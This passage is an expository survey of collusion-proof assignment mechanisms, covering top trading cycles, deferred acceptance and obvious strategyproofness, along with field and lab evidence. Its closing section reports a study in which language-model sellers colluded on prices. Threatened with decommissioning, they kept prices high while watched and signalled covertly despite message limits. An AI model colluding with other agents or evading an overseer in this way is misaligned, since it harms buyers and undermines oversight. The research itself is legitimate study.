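- When agent 2 is the one who wants a, either agent 1 or agent 3 misses out on b. That agent and agent 2 can submit each other's lists, which produces one of the first two profiles. Agent 2 wins b there and trades it for a.

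The last case always allows collusion, so every efficient mechanism fails. The proof doesn't use strategyproofness, so requiring group strategyproofness as well cannot help.

Hervé Moulin's 1995 version of reallocation-proofness drops the extra condition but requires both agents to gain strictly. Choosing in turn satisfies this version, because the agent who chooses earlier could have picked anything its partner gets later, so a swap never gives it something better than honesty would. According to Fujinaka and Wakayama, when each agent starts with one task, top trading cycles is the only individually rational and strategyproof mechanism that satisfies Moulin's version. Pápai's condition would not single out top trading cycles, because leaving everyone with their own task also satisfies it.

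### How a broker gets around its restriction

Pápai's condition does rule out brokers. In the earlier example of a mechanism with a broker, agent 1 brokers a, so it can trade that task but cannot take it while another agent wants it. Agent 2 owns b and agent 3 owns c. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both rank the tasks a, b, c, and agent 3 ranks them c, a, b. Agent 1 can claim to prefer c to b, and agent 3 can claim to want a most:

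| Who lies | Tasks of agents 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | b, a, c |
| Only agent 1 | b, a, c |
| Only agent 3 | b, a, c |
| Agents 1 and 3 | c, b, a |

After the joint lie, agents 1 and 3 swap tasks. Agent 1 gets a, its first choice, and agent 3 gets c, which it would have had anyway. Neither risks anything by lying, since a lie by only one of them changes nothing. If the manager made agent 1 a broker to keep it off task a, the swap gets around that restriction.

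A manager can notice such schemes. If a mechanism is efficient for the reported lists, no two agents who reported honestly will both want to swap afterwards. So if two agents ask to swap, at least one of them must have misreported or changed their mind. Refusing all swaps would stop the collusion, but it would also hurt agents whose circumstances have changed.

In one setting, top trading cycles needs only two-way trades. Suppose doctors exchange on-call dates over a holiday, and each has a worst date and prefers dates further from it. A doctor's favourite remaining date is then always the first or the last, so everyone points to the owner of one of those two dates and no cycle includes more than two doctors. Fujinaka and Wakayama prove that if the manager permits only two-way exchanges here, top trading cycles is the only individually rational mechanism that satisfies Moulin's version, even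 without assuming strategyproofness.

### Uncertainty about colleagues' preferences

A coalition may also have to agree on its lie before it knows what others will report. *Robust group strategy-proofness* (Kivinen and Tumennasan, 2021) gives an example with top trading cycles. Agents 1, 2 and 3 own tasks a, b and c, respectively. Agents 1 and 2 each value c at 10, the other's task at 6 and their own at 1. Agent 3 ranks its own task last, and the other two think it equally likely to prefer a or b.

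If everyone is honest, agent 3 trades with whichever of agents 1 and 2 owns the task it prefers. That agent gets c, worth 10, and the other keeps its own task, worth 1, so agents 1 and 2 each expect 5.5. If they both claim to want each other's task most, they swap at once and each gets 6 for certain.

Top trading cycles is group strategyproof, so the lie must hurt one of the two agents who tell it, whichever task agent 3 prefers. The one who would have traded with agent 3 loses 4. But neither knows in advance who that will be, so the lie works as insurance for both.

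Agent 1 still has an incentive to break the agreement. If it reports honestly while agent 2 lies, agent 1 always gets c, either by swapping with agent 3 when agent 3 prefers a, or through a three-way trade when agent 3 prefers b. Agent 1 then expects 10 instead of 6, while agent 2 expects only 3.5. The agreement therefore depends on trust, as collusion over lotteries does.

Whether the insurance is worthwhile depends on how much the agents value their second choice. If they value it at 4 and agree that agent 3 is equally likely to prefer a or b, they are better off being honest. But suppose agent 1 thinks there is an 80 percent chance that agent 3 prefers b, while agent 2 thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it prefers a. Each then expects only 2.8 from honesty, so both would accept a guaranteed 4.

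### Robust group strategyproofness

Kivinen and Tumennasan want a condition that doesn't depend on such numbers. They ask whether each member of a coalition could hold some beliefs that justify a joint lie, including the belief that its partners could justify it too.

A simple decision shows how this works. Two agents will meet at 9, 10 or 11, and the manager picks the earlier of their favourite hours. They consider an agreement that both will claim to prefer 11:

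1. An agent who prefers 9 refuses, because honesty gets it 9.
2. An agent who prefers 10, and then 11, gains only if its partner prefers 9. But that partner would have refused.
3. An agent who prefers 11 gains only if its partner prefers 9 or 10. Neither kind of partner would still be in the agreement.

The agreement therefore collapses. In general, a coalition $S$ can *rationalise* a joint lie $R'_S$ if each member $i$ has a nonempty set $T_i$ of possible true rankings that survives this process. For every ranking $R_i$ in $T_i$, there must be rankings of the other members, taken from their own sets, and some rankings of the agents outside the coalition, such that

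$$f_i(R'_S, R_{-S}) \; P_i \; f_i(R).$$

A mechanism is *robustly group strategyproof* if no coalition can rationalise any joint lie. In the example with top trading cycles, the sets can contain only the true rankings. Agent 1 justifies the lie by believing that agent 3 prefers b, while agent 2 justifies it by believing that agent 3 prefers a.

Each member must gain strictly under some belief, so the condition implies weak group strategyproofness but not the strong version. In an example from Kivinen and Tumennasan, agent 1 gets its favourite of three tasks, and agent 2 gets whichever task agent 1 ranks second. Agent 1 can help agent 2 by misreporting its second choice, and it still gets its own favourite. Because agent 1 never gains from this lie, no belief can rationalise it.

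Choosing in turn is robustly group strategyproof. The first member of a coalition to choose has no reason to join, whatever it believes about the others, and the same then applies to the next member.

Kivinen and Tumennasan prove that deferred acceptance is robustly group strategyproof if and only if the priorities satisfy a stricter condition than Ergin's. When there is one of each task, the same two agents must hold the first two places in every task's priority order, and everyone else must come in the same order for every task. Ergin's condition also allows two adjacent agents further down the order to swap places from task to task.

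An example adapted from theirs shows why a pair further back causes trouble. Agent 1 has the highest priority for every task and takes either a or b. Agent 2 has priority over agent 3 for a and c, but agent 3 has priority over agent 2 for b. Agent 2 ranks the tasks b, a, c, and agent 3 ranks them a, b, c. Each considers moving its second choice to the bottom of its list:

| Agent 1 takes | Tasks of agents 2 and 3 if both are honest | Tasks of agents 2 and 3 if both lie |
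|---|---|---|
| a | c, b | b, c |
| b | a, c | c, a |

If agent 1 is equally likely to take either task, agents 2 and 3 each have an even chance of getting their second or last choice when everyone reports honestly. The lie replaces the second choice with the first, so both gain in expectation regardless of how much they value each task, even though the mechanism is group strategyproof in the strong sense.

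A pair at the front does not have this problem, because nobody chooses before it. An agent in that pair misses its favourite task only if its partner has priority for the task and also ranks it first. The partner then gets its first choice and has no reason to collude.

The same condition on priorities is necessary for top trading cycles but not sufficient. When there is one of each task, deferred acceptance and top trading cycles give the same assignments under these priorities, so both pass. They can differ when a task has several places. In one example, tasks a and b have one place each and c has two. Agents 1, 2 and 3 have the highest priority for a, b and c respectively. Agents 1 and 3 both rank the tasks b, a, c, but they agree that agent 1 will report b, c, a and agent 3 will report a, c, b:

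| Agent 2's first choice | Tasks of agents 1 and 3 if both are honest | Tasks of agents 1 and 3 if both lie |
|---|---|---|
| c | a, b | b, a |
| b | a, c | c, a |

Agent 1 gains if agent 2 wants c, and agent 3 gains if agent 2 wants b. Deferred acceptance resists all such lies under these priorities. Kivinen and Tumennasan conclude that it does better than top trading cycles by this standard, since it meets the standard whenever top trading cycles does. This advantage is probably small for most managers because few priorities qualify.

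Letting coalition members tell each other their true rankings does not help either. Kivinen and Tumennasan report that the condition for deferred acceptance stays the same. In the examples above, the uncertainty is about an agent outside the coalition.

### Procedures that make honesty obvious

In the deferred acceptance example, agents 2 and 3 are gambling on which task agent 1 will take. If agent 1 chose in front of them before they reported, they would already know. Once agent 1 has taken a, for instance, agent 3 knows that it would get b by reporting honestly and lose b by keeping its promise. Only a binding agreement could hold in that case.

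Li (2017) studies step-by-step procedures of this kind in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at every point where an agent could first depart from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of sticking to it. A mechanism is *obviously strategyproof* if some step-by-step procedure makes honesty obviously dominant for every agent.

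The auction for one task, which pays the winner the second-lowest bid, illustrates the difference. Suppose an agent's cost is 5. If it bids 6, it might win and receive 9, and if it bids 5, it might lose and get nothing. Bidding 5 is still the best policy, but the agent can't see this by comparing the best result of lying with the worst result of honesty. It has to reason case by case about what the others might bid.

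Suppose the manager instead announces a high payment and lowers it until only one agent is still willing to do the task. An agent with a cost of 5 that quits at 7 gets nothing. Staying is obviously right, because at worst the agent quits at 5 and still gets nothing.

Li shows that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when an agent can recognise it as best without such case-by-case reasoning. Mechanisms with obviously dominant strategies also require less trust in the manager, because they are the ones a manager can credibly run when each agent can check only its own dealings with the manager.

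These mechanisms are weakly group strategyproof. When a coalition departs from honesty, some member lies first. Until then, everything has happened as it would have if everyone were honest. At that point, the worst result this member could get by staying honest is at least as good as the best it could get by lying. The member therefore does no better than if everyone had been honest, whatever its partners do later, so the coalition's lie cannot make every member strictly better off.

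The strong version does not follow, because the first agent to lie may lose nothing. In the auction, an agent that will lose anyway can quit early to raise the winner's payment. Ruth can also still do her favour in an obviously strategyproof procedure where she reports first and the juniors then choose in turn.

Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2025), in *Group Obvious Strategy-proofness*, ask whether making honesty obvious to coalitions as well as individuals is harder than making it obvious to individuals alone. They require every joint lie to involve at least one member whose worst result from returning to honesty, while the partners keep lying, is at least as good as the best result from going along. They prove that every obviously strategyproof mechanism already meets this requirement.

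In a *round-table* procedure, agents take turns publicly revealing a little more about their preferences. If honesty is best for each agent in such a procedure, whatever strategies the others follow, it is also *obviously best*, for coalitions as well as individuals. This is because the others can react to what an agent reveals, so a strategy that is best against every possible reaction must do at least as well with the worst reaction as any alternative does with the best one.

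### Which assignment mechanisms qualify

Choosing in turn is obviously strategyproof if the agents pick in person. Li proved that top trading cycles is not, once three or more agents each own a task. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 own a, b and c, and everyone ranks their own task last. At some point the manager must ask one of them a question that reveals which of the other two tasks it prefers. Suppose agent 1 is asked first and prefers b to c. If it is honest, it may still keep a, because agents 2 and 3 may want each other's tasks. If it claims to prefer c, it may get c. Honesty is therefore not obviously the best strategy, because the best result of lying is better than the worst result of honesty.

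The problem disappears when there are only two owners. The manager can ask agent 1 whether it owns its favourite task. If so, agent 1 takes it and leaves. If not, the manager asks agent 2 the same question. If both say no, each wants something the other owns, and they swap. An agent who says no keeps all its tasks in the meantime, so at worst it later takes the best of them, which is the most it could get by falsely saying yes.

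Mandal and Roy (2020), in *Obviously Strategy-proof Implementation of Assignment Rules*, prove that an efficient and non-bossy mechanism is obviously strategyproof if and only if it is a hierarchical exchange in which at most two agents own all the remaining tasks at any stage. This excludes mechanisms that need a broker. They also correct an earlier result by Peter Troyan, whose condition on priorities is sufficient but not necessary for top trading cycles to be obviously strategyproof.

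The deferred acceptance example above also qualifies. Agent 1 first owns every task, and after it leaves, agents 2 and 3 own the remaining tasks between them. This rule is vulnerable to the bet on agent 1's choice if the manager collects sealed lists, but not if the manager asks the agents in order.

Deferred acceptance always produces a stable assignment, so it is not obviously strategyproof in general. Mandal and Roy cite a result by Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski that no mechanism with this property is obviously strategyproof for applicants if all preferences are possible.

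Top trading cycles can qualify when preferences are restricted, as with the doctors who each have a worst date. Only the owners of the first and last remaining dates matter at any stage, so there are never more than two owners to question.

*Obvious Dominance and Random Priority* proves that random serial dictatorship is the only mechanism that is obviously strategyproof, efficient and symmetric, meaning that it treats all agents alike. As before, it protects against coalitions only after the manager has drawn the order.

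Li assumes that the procedure covers everything that happens between the agents. Li's examples of what this rules out include sending another agent money afterwards and throwing a brick through its window, but it also rules out swaps. Even when agents choose in turn, which is as transparent as a mechanism can be, agent 1 can still take b to trade it to agent 3.

### Lies that are easy to spot

In 2020, Troyan and Thayer Morrill proposed a condition weaker than strategyproofness, whereas obvious strategyproofness is stronger. They call a lie *obvious* if the best task an agent could get by lying is better than the best it could get by being honest, or if the worst task it could get by lying is better than the worst it could get by being honest. A mechanism is *not obviously manipulable* if no agent has an obvious lie, even if an agent sometimes has a profitable one.

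This test is too easy to pass when each agent already owns a task. Demoor, Jané-Ballarín and colleagues (2026), in *Non-obvious Manipulability with Groups in Shapley–Scarf Housing Markets*, prove that every individually rational and efficient mechanism passes. At best, an honest agent gets its favourite task, which happens if that task's owner wants only the agent's task in return. At worst, it keeps its own task, since individual rationality rules out anything worse. A lie cannot improve the best case, and it cannot improve the worst case because the others may all insist on keeping what they have.

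Three papers from 2026 therefore bring in groups, in different ways. The one that singles out top trading cycles is by Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura (2026), in *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles*. They consider all the assignments that could follow a coalition's reports, depending on what everyone else reports. For the coalition, one assignment improves on another if some member gains and none loses. The best assignments are those that no other possible assignment improves on, and the worst are those that don't improve on any other. A joint lie is an *obvious group manipulation* if at least one of these holds:

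- Some best assignment under the lie improves on every best assignment under honesty.
- Some worst assignment under honesty is one that every worst assignment under the lie improves on.

Bonifacio, Arribillaga and Fioravanti define the best and worst cases separately for each member. When two members want the same task, each has a best case in which it gets that task, even though no single assignment can give the task to both. The joint definition of Doi and colleagues includes only results that the members could get in the same assignment.

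Doi and colleagues prove that top trading cycles is the only individually rational and pair-efficient mechanism without obvious group manipulations. The result also holds if, instead of pair efficiency, they require that the mechanism can produce every assignment. This strengthens Takamiya's theorem, which assumed full group strategyproofness. The absence of obvious group manipulations neither implies strategyproofness nor follows from it.

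The proof is short if we assume full efficiency. Suppose an individually rational and efficient mechanism differs from top trading cycles at some profile. Its assignment is then outside the core, so some agents could trade their own tasks in a cycle that makes at least one of them better off and none worse off. Suppose each of them ranks the task it would get from this trade first and its own task second. Individual rationality ensures that each gets one of these two tasks, and efficiency ensures that the trade takes place, whatever the other agents report. Misreporting therefore guarantees the coalition a better result than one that truthful reports can lead to, so its worst case improves.

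Demoor and colleagues study agents who lie alone but know the reports of their own group, such as a department. An agent judges a lie by its best and worst outcomes across the possible reports of outsiders. The resulting condition on mechanisms is equivalent to strategyproofness when everyone is in one group, and to Troyan and Morrill's condition when each agent is its own group.

The new condition allows mechanisms other than top trading cycles. In one of their examples, agents 1 and 2 form a group and agent 3 is on its own. The agents own a, b and c, and rank them c, b, a; c, a, b; and b, a, c. The mechanism first runs top trading cycles within each group and then runs it again for everyone, starting from the tasks they now hold:

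| Mechanism | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top trading cycles for everyone at once | a | c | b |
| Top trading cycles within groups first | c | a | b |

When everyone trades at once, agent 1 keeps its last choice, although it could have gotten b by trading within its group. A group might therefore refuse to join a larger exchange. Demoor and colleagues are thinking of kidney exchange, where hospitals have withheld their easiest-to-match patient-donor pairs. If agents trade within their groups first, each is guaranteed to do at least as well as it would if its group traded alone.

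The drawback is that agent 2 can gain by lying. If it reports c, b, a, it refuses the trade with agent 1 and can then trade b to agent 3 for c. Demoor and colleagues don't count this lie as obvious, because agent 2 doesn't know what agent 3 will report. If agent 3 wants to keep c, agent 2 is left with b, its last choice, whereas an honest report would have guaranteed a.

The same mechanism fails the standard of Doi and colleagues. Agents 2 and 3 can agree to rank each other's task first and their own second, which guarantees that they swap. The lie is risky for an agent who knows only its own department, but two agents from different departments can remove the risk by talking to each other.

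## Evidence on how participants report and coordinate

Pycia and Ünver defend group strategyproofness partly by noting that people have coordinated their reports in school choice and organ transplants. They add that coordinated reporting is often the only way to collude. For example, two students cannot trade dormitory rooms without the school's approval. Reviewers of scientific papers have also colluded, which is the case closest to task assignment. None of these groups gained by misreporting their preferences to a group strategyproof mechanism.

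### Parents in Boston

From 1999 to 2005, Boston assigned over 75,000 children to public schools using the *Boston mechanism*, which fills first choices before second choices. This is the rule under which Bert lost the audit. Here the families are the agents and the school places are the tasks. The mechanism is not strategyproof, so it is not group strategyproof either.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) describes the West Zone Parents Group, whose roughly 180 members met regularly before admissions to discuss their choices. The minutes of an October 2003 meeting include a recommendation to rank either a less popular school first, or a popular school first and a less popular one second. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) quotes archived messages from the group's email list. Parents ask one another who is ranking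 a school first, and one worries that a favourite has become too popular to be a safe second choice.

In these messages, parents share their plans, but nobody agrees to submit a particular list. They don't need to, because under the Boston mechanism a family that knows where others will apply can gain by misreporting on its own.

The city's records for 2001–02 are consistent with this. The Lyndon school had 50 kindergarten places, and 151 families ranked it first but only 45 ranked it second. The other schools in its zone received a total of 839 first choices and 655 second choices. Many families seem to have known that a popular school is a wasted second choice, but others did not. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues count 391 elementary applicants who ranked oversubscribed schools first and second and had only a lottery number to help them at the first. Of these, 29 percent got none of the schools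 they had listed, compared with 6 percent of all elementary applicants.

Pathak and Sönmez analyze who gains when some families always report honestly and the rest report strategically. In effect, an honest family loses its priority to the strategic families at every school it does not rank first.

Strategic families can still hurt one another if they don't coordinate. Suppose two schools, a and b, have one place each. Family 1 prefers a but has priority at b, and family 2 prefers b but has priority at a. If each plays safe by listing first the school where it has priority, both get their second choice, and neither can do better by changing its list alone. If they agree to list their true preferences, both get their first choice. Pathak and Sönmez also show that a strategic family never gains when a naive one learns to strategise, and they take this as a sign that groups like this one exist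 partly to coordinate. In their simulations with Boston data, though, fewer than one child per grade and year on average got a different school under good coordination than under bad. The parents' advantage probably came almost entirely from knowing the rule and which schools were popular.

The group's leader opposed reform at a public hearing in June 2005, saying "Don't change the algorithm, but give us more resources". The next month the city chose deferred acceptance, which is strategyproof and weakly group strategyproof, over the other candidate, top trading cycles, which is strongly group strategyproof. Under deferred acceptance, a family could still help another by not listing a school it had no chance of getting, but neither paper describes anyone doing so.

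### Hospitals that act for their patients

A hospital can coordinate reports without any agreement among patients, because it reports for all of them. In kidney exchange, suppose patient 1 could swap donors with either patient 2 or patient 3, who cannot swap with each other. Patients 1 and 2 attend the same hospital. If the exchange programme matches patient 1 with patient 3, patient 2 gets no kidney. The hospital can avoid this by arranging the swap between its own two patients without entering them in the programme. Patient 1 gets a kidney either way, so the arrangement helps patient 2 at no loss to patient 1, as Ruth's favour helped Ines.

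Choosing patient 2 instead would not solve the problem, since patients 1 and 3 might be the ones who share a hospital. No programme that always carries out a possible swap is group strategyproof here. Itai Ashlagi and Alvin Roth, whom Pycia and Ünver cite, reported in 2014 that hospitals have withheld easy-to-match pairs in this way.

Hospitals have also been accused of lying about priorities. In 2003, US prosecutors alleged that three Chicago hospitals had made liver patients look sicker than they were to move them up the waiting list. A surgeon at one of the hospitals had reported the practice. A waiting list works much like choosing in turn, which is group strategyproof, but that property only covers misreported preferences, and the hospitals were accused of falsifying the order.

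### Reviewers who bid for their friends' papers

Large computer science conferences ask reviewers to bid on the papers they would like to review. The organisers typically combine the bids with a measure of how well each paper fits the reviewer's expertise, then choose the assignment with the highest total score.

Choosing the assignment with the highest total bid is not strategyproof. Suppose Rita and Sam will review one paper each. Rita bids 3 for paper x and 2 for paper y, while Sam bids 4 for x and 1 for y. The highest total is 6, with Sam reviewing x. If Rita instead bids 5 for x and 0 for y, the highest total is still 6, but now she gets x.

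In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman described how *collusion rings* exploit systems that assign papers to reviewers. Members share the titles of their supposedly anonymous submissions, hide their conflicts of interest, bid for one another's papers and then review them favourably. Littman was writing as an insider to warn others, and he did not measure how common the rings are.

A group strategyproof mechanism would not stop a ring of reviewers who seek their friends' papers, because the members really do want those papers and their bids are truthful in the sense the theorems use. If reviewers chose in turn, a ring member would take a friend's paper. The ring harms the other authors, who do not take part in the mechanism. Organisers have to detect the conflicts of interest, or limit how far a bid can raise the chance of getting a particular paper.

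### Truth-telling in the laboratory

Researchers can rarely tell from field data what people truly want. In the laboratory, they can set subjects' preferences by paying more for some tasks than for others, then count how many subjects submit their true ranking.

The standard design comes from a 2006 experiment by Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez, in which each subject submitted one list. Depending on the preferences, 56 or 72 percent were truthful under deferred acceptance, 43 or 50 percent under top trading cycles, and 14 or 28 percent under the Boston mechanism. (Some later papers swap the figures for the first two mechanisms.) Other experiments have found truthful reporting rates of 57 to 82 percent for deferred acceptance and 62 to 96 percent for top trading cycles. Strong incentives and good advice do not eliminate misreporting. When researchers tested recent participants in the American match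 for hospital residents, 23 percent failed to report truthfully.

These rates do not show how many subjects understand that honesty is best, because a confused subject may just copy the ranking on the payment sheet. To distinguish the two groups, Guillen and Veszteg (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in experimental matching markets*, also test reversed mechanisms. These first apply to the task at the bottom of each list and work upwards, so the best strategy is to submit the true ranking in reverse order. The instructions differ from those for the standard mechanisms by only a few words.

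In one experiment, 209 students in Tokyo each competed against three computers for four school places worth 1,000, 500, 200 and 50 yen. Each student had priority for the second-best place, which made it tempting to rank that place first.

| Mechanism | Submitted the best list | Submitted the true ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 68% | 68% |
| Top trading cycles | 46% | 46% |
| Reversed deferred acceptance | 16% | 31% |
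| Reversed top trading cycles | 26% | 22% |

Honesty was nearly half as common when it was a mistake as when it was the best strategy. Guillen and Veszteg conclude that about half of the truth-telling under the ordinary mechanisms is habit. They also asked questions to test understanding, and only 14 of the 209 students both submitted the best list and answered as the theory predicts. In the published version, *Strategy-proofness in experimental matching markets* (2021), they estimate that 14 to 31 percent of subjects behave consistently with rationality under the reversed mechanisms.

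Subjects worked out an example by hand about as well under the reversed mechanisms as under the ordinary ones, so the reversed procedures were probably not much harder to follow. However, they rated the reversed form of top trading cycles as more difficult than the ordinary one.

### Hearing that others lie

Under a strategyproof mechanism, an agent can ignore what others report. Guillen and Hakimov (2014), in *Monkey see, monkey do*, tested whether people do. They analysed the choices of 180 subjects in Berlin, who used top trading cycles against three computers. Everyone played a baseline round in which they knew the computers' preferences and knew that the computers would report them honestly. Each subject also played one of four variants:

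| What subjects knew about the computers in the variant | Truthful in the baseline | Truthful in the variant |
|---|---|---|
| At least one lies, but not how | 74% | 44% |
| One lies in a way that blocks the subject's first choice | 59% | 28% |
| One lies in a way that does not affect the subject's first choice | 57% | 31% |
| They report whatever pays them best | 63% | 46% |

Truth-telling fell in every variant. In the second row, subjects who swapped their top two choices lost nothing, because they could not get their first choice. In the third row, subjects could still get their first choice, but almost as many misreported. Only 31 percent of all subjects were truthful in both rounds.

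Rumours can therefore do damage even under a group strategyproof mechanism. If employees hear that a few colleagues are misreporting their preferences, some will start misreporting too, to their own detriment. A parents' group that kept recommending its old strategies after Boston changed its school assignment mechanism could have had the same effect.

### Picking instead of ranking

Bó and Hakimov (2022), in *Pick-an-Object Mechanisms*, compare ways of running the same mechanism. Subjects either submit a ranking or pick a task from a menu, then pick again from a smaller menu if they lose it. Bó and Hakimov also test obviously strategyproof versions, which exist for choosing in turn and, under suitable priorities, for top trading cycles.

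The obviously strategyproof versions produced the most truth-telling. Under top trading cycles, subjects were truthful more often when they picked from menus than when they ranked the tasks, but the format made no difference when subjects chose in turn. In the obviously strategyproof version of top trading cycles, 93 percent of choices were truthful when honesty meant taking one's favourite task immediately, but only 56 percent were when it meant passing and waiting for something better.

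People do best when they can simply take what they want. But the obviously strategyproof versions were no more efficient than the menus, because the mistakes subjects still made in them were more likely to cost money.

### Nobody has tested agreements

No laboratory experiment on these mechanisms appears to have let subjects agree on their lists before submitting them. Subjects in the Tokyo and Berlin experiments could not do so because each played against computers. There is therefore no measured rate of collusion to compare with the rates of individual truth-telling, and no direct evidence that people collude less under a group strategyproof mechanism.

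A simple experiment could use the running example. Three subjects could chat before using deferred acceptance, and the experimenter could record how often agent 3 moves c to the top of its list to help the other two. The same subjects could then use top trading cycles, with and without permission to swap tasks afterwards.

Few subjects understand why honesty is best for them, and finding a favour like agent 3's takes more insight, so most groups would probably miss it. But a coalition needs only one member who understands the mechanism, as long as the others follow instructions. Earlier experiments by Guillen, Hakimov and others found that advice, right or wrong, easily sways most subjects.

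### Language models as agents

People may soon let software submit rankings for them. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested how well matching mechanisms work with large language models as agents. They used GPT-5.2, with its optional reasoning switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, neither of which is still among the strongest models. Five agents competed for five partners in settings described as job markets, high school admissions or nursery places. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes profitable lies easier to find. The researchers ran each combination of mechanism, setting, preferences and model 100 times.

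They reused instructions and preferences from an experiment with people by Claudia Cerrone, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Onur Kesten for deferred acceptance and Kesten's mechanism. Kesten's mechanism removes applications like agent 3's and is not strategyproof. The human results for random serial dictatorship come from other experiments with different instructions, so that comparison is less direct.

| Mechanism | Truthful people | Truthful language-model agents |
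|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | about 55% | 95% |
| Kesten's mechanism | about 70% | 87% |
| Random serial dictatorship | 40–60% | 99–100% |

People reported their preferences truthfully more often under Kesten's mechanism than under deferred acceptance, while the language models did so less often, as theory predicts. The models misreported most under the Boston mechanism, where doing so usually got them a better assignment. Under Kesten's mechanism, misreporting often got them a worse one.

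Top trading cycles was the exception among the strategyproof mechanisms. Under it, Gemini was truthful in roughly 70 to 90 percent of cases, less often than under Kesten's mechanism, while GPT-5.2 was usually more truthful than under Kesten's. Averaged over the mechanisms, truth-telling was about four percentage points lower when the wording described a job market than when it described a school or nursery.

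High rates need not mean that the models worked out the incentives. Hoshino and colleagues found that the models sometimes named the mechanism and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompts mentioned neither. The models may have been recalling textbook advice, which would help them under a familiar mechanism but hurt them under an unfamiliar one. The reversed mechanisms of Guillen and Veszteg could test this, but Hoshino and colleagues did not use them. They also did not test collusion. Each model submitted one ranking without exchanging messages with its competitors, and the researchers did not look for joint misreports.

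*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) did let language models talk to their competitors, in a market with prices. Five sellers and five buyers traded for 30 rounds. Each unit cost a seller 80 dollars and was worth 100 to a buyer. Each sale was priced at the average of the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price, so even a seller acting alone could gain by asking for more than its cost. GPT-4.1 played all the agents in the main comparison, and in half of the sessions each seller could send a message to the other sellers every round.

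The sellers coordinated more with messages, according to another language model that scored their written reasoning without seeing the messages. Their asking prices rose above the competitive level of 90 and moved closer together. The average sale price was 90.52 with messages and 87.71 without, but total profit was lower, at about $451 compared with $613. The uncertainty ranges for both price and profit overlap, so the clearest finding is that the sellers tried to collude, and it is doubtful that they gained.

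Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers coordinated less than GPT-4.1 sellers and were more willing to compromise with buyers. Pressure mattered more than the choice of model. When the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers with poor margins, the average price rose to about 96, and it stayed there even when the sellers knew an overseer was reading their messages. Without that pressure, the overseer reduced coordination and the price fell to about 86. Even when the overseer punished sellers by limiting them to five characters per message, they still tried to signal, for example with a single downward arrow.

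These sellers set prices repeatedly and could see how the others responded. They did not rank tasks or submit reports to an assignment mechanism. A manager who lets language models report preferences and message one another therefore has no evidence on whether they would find a favour like agent 3's, or keep an agreement that one of them would gain by breaking.
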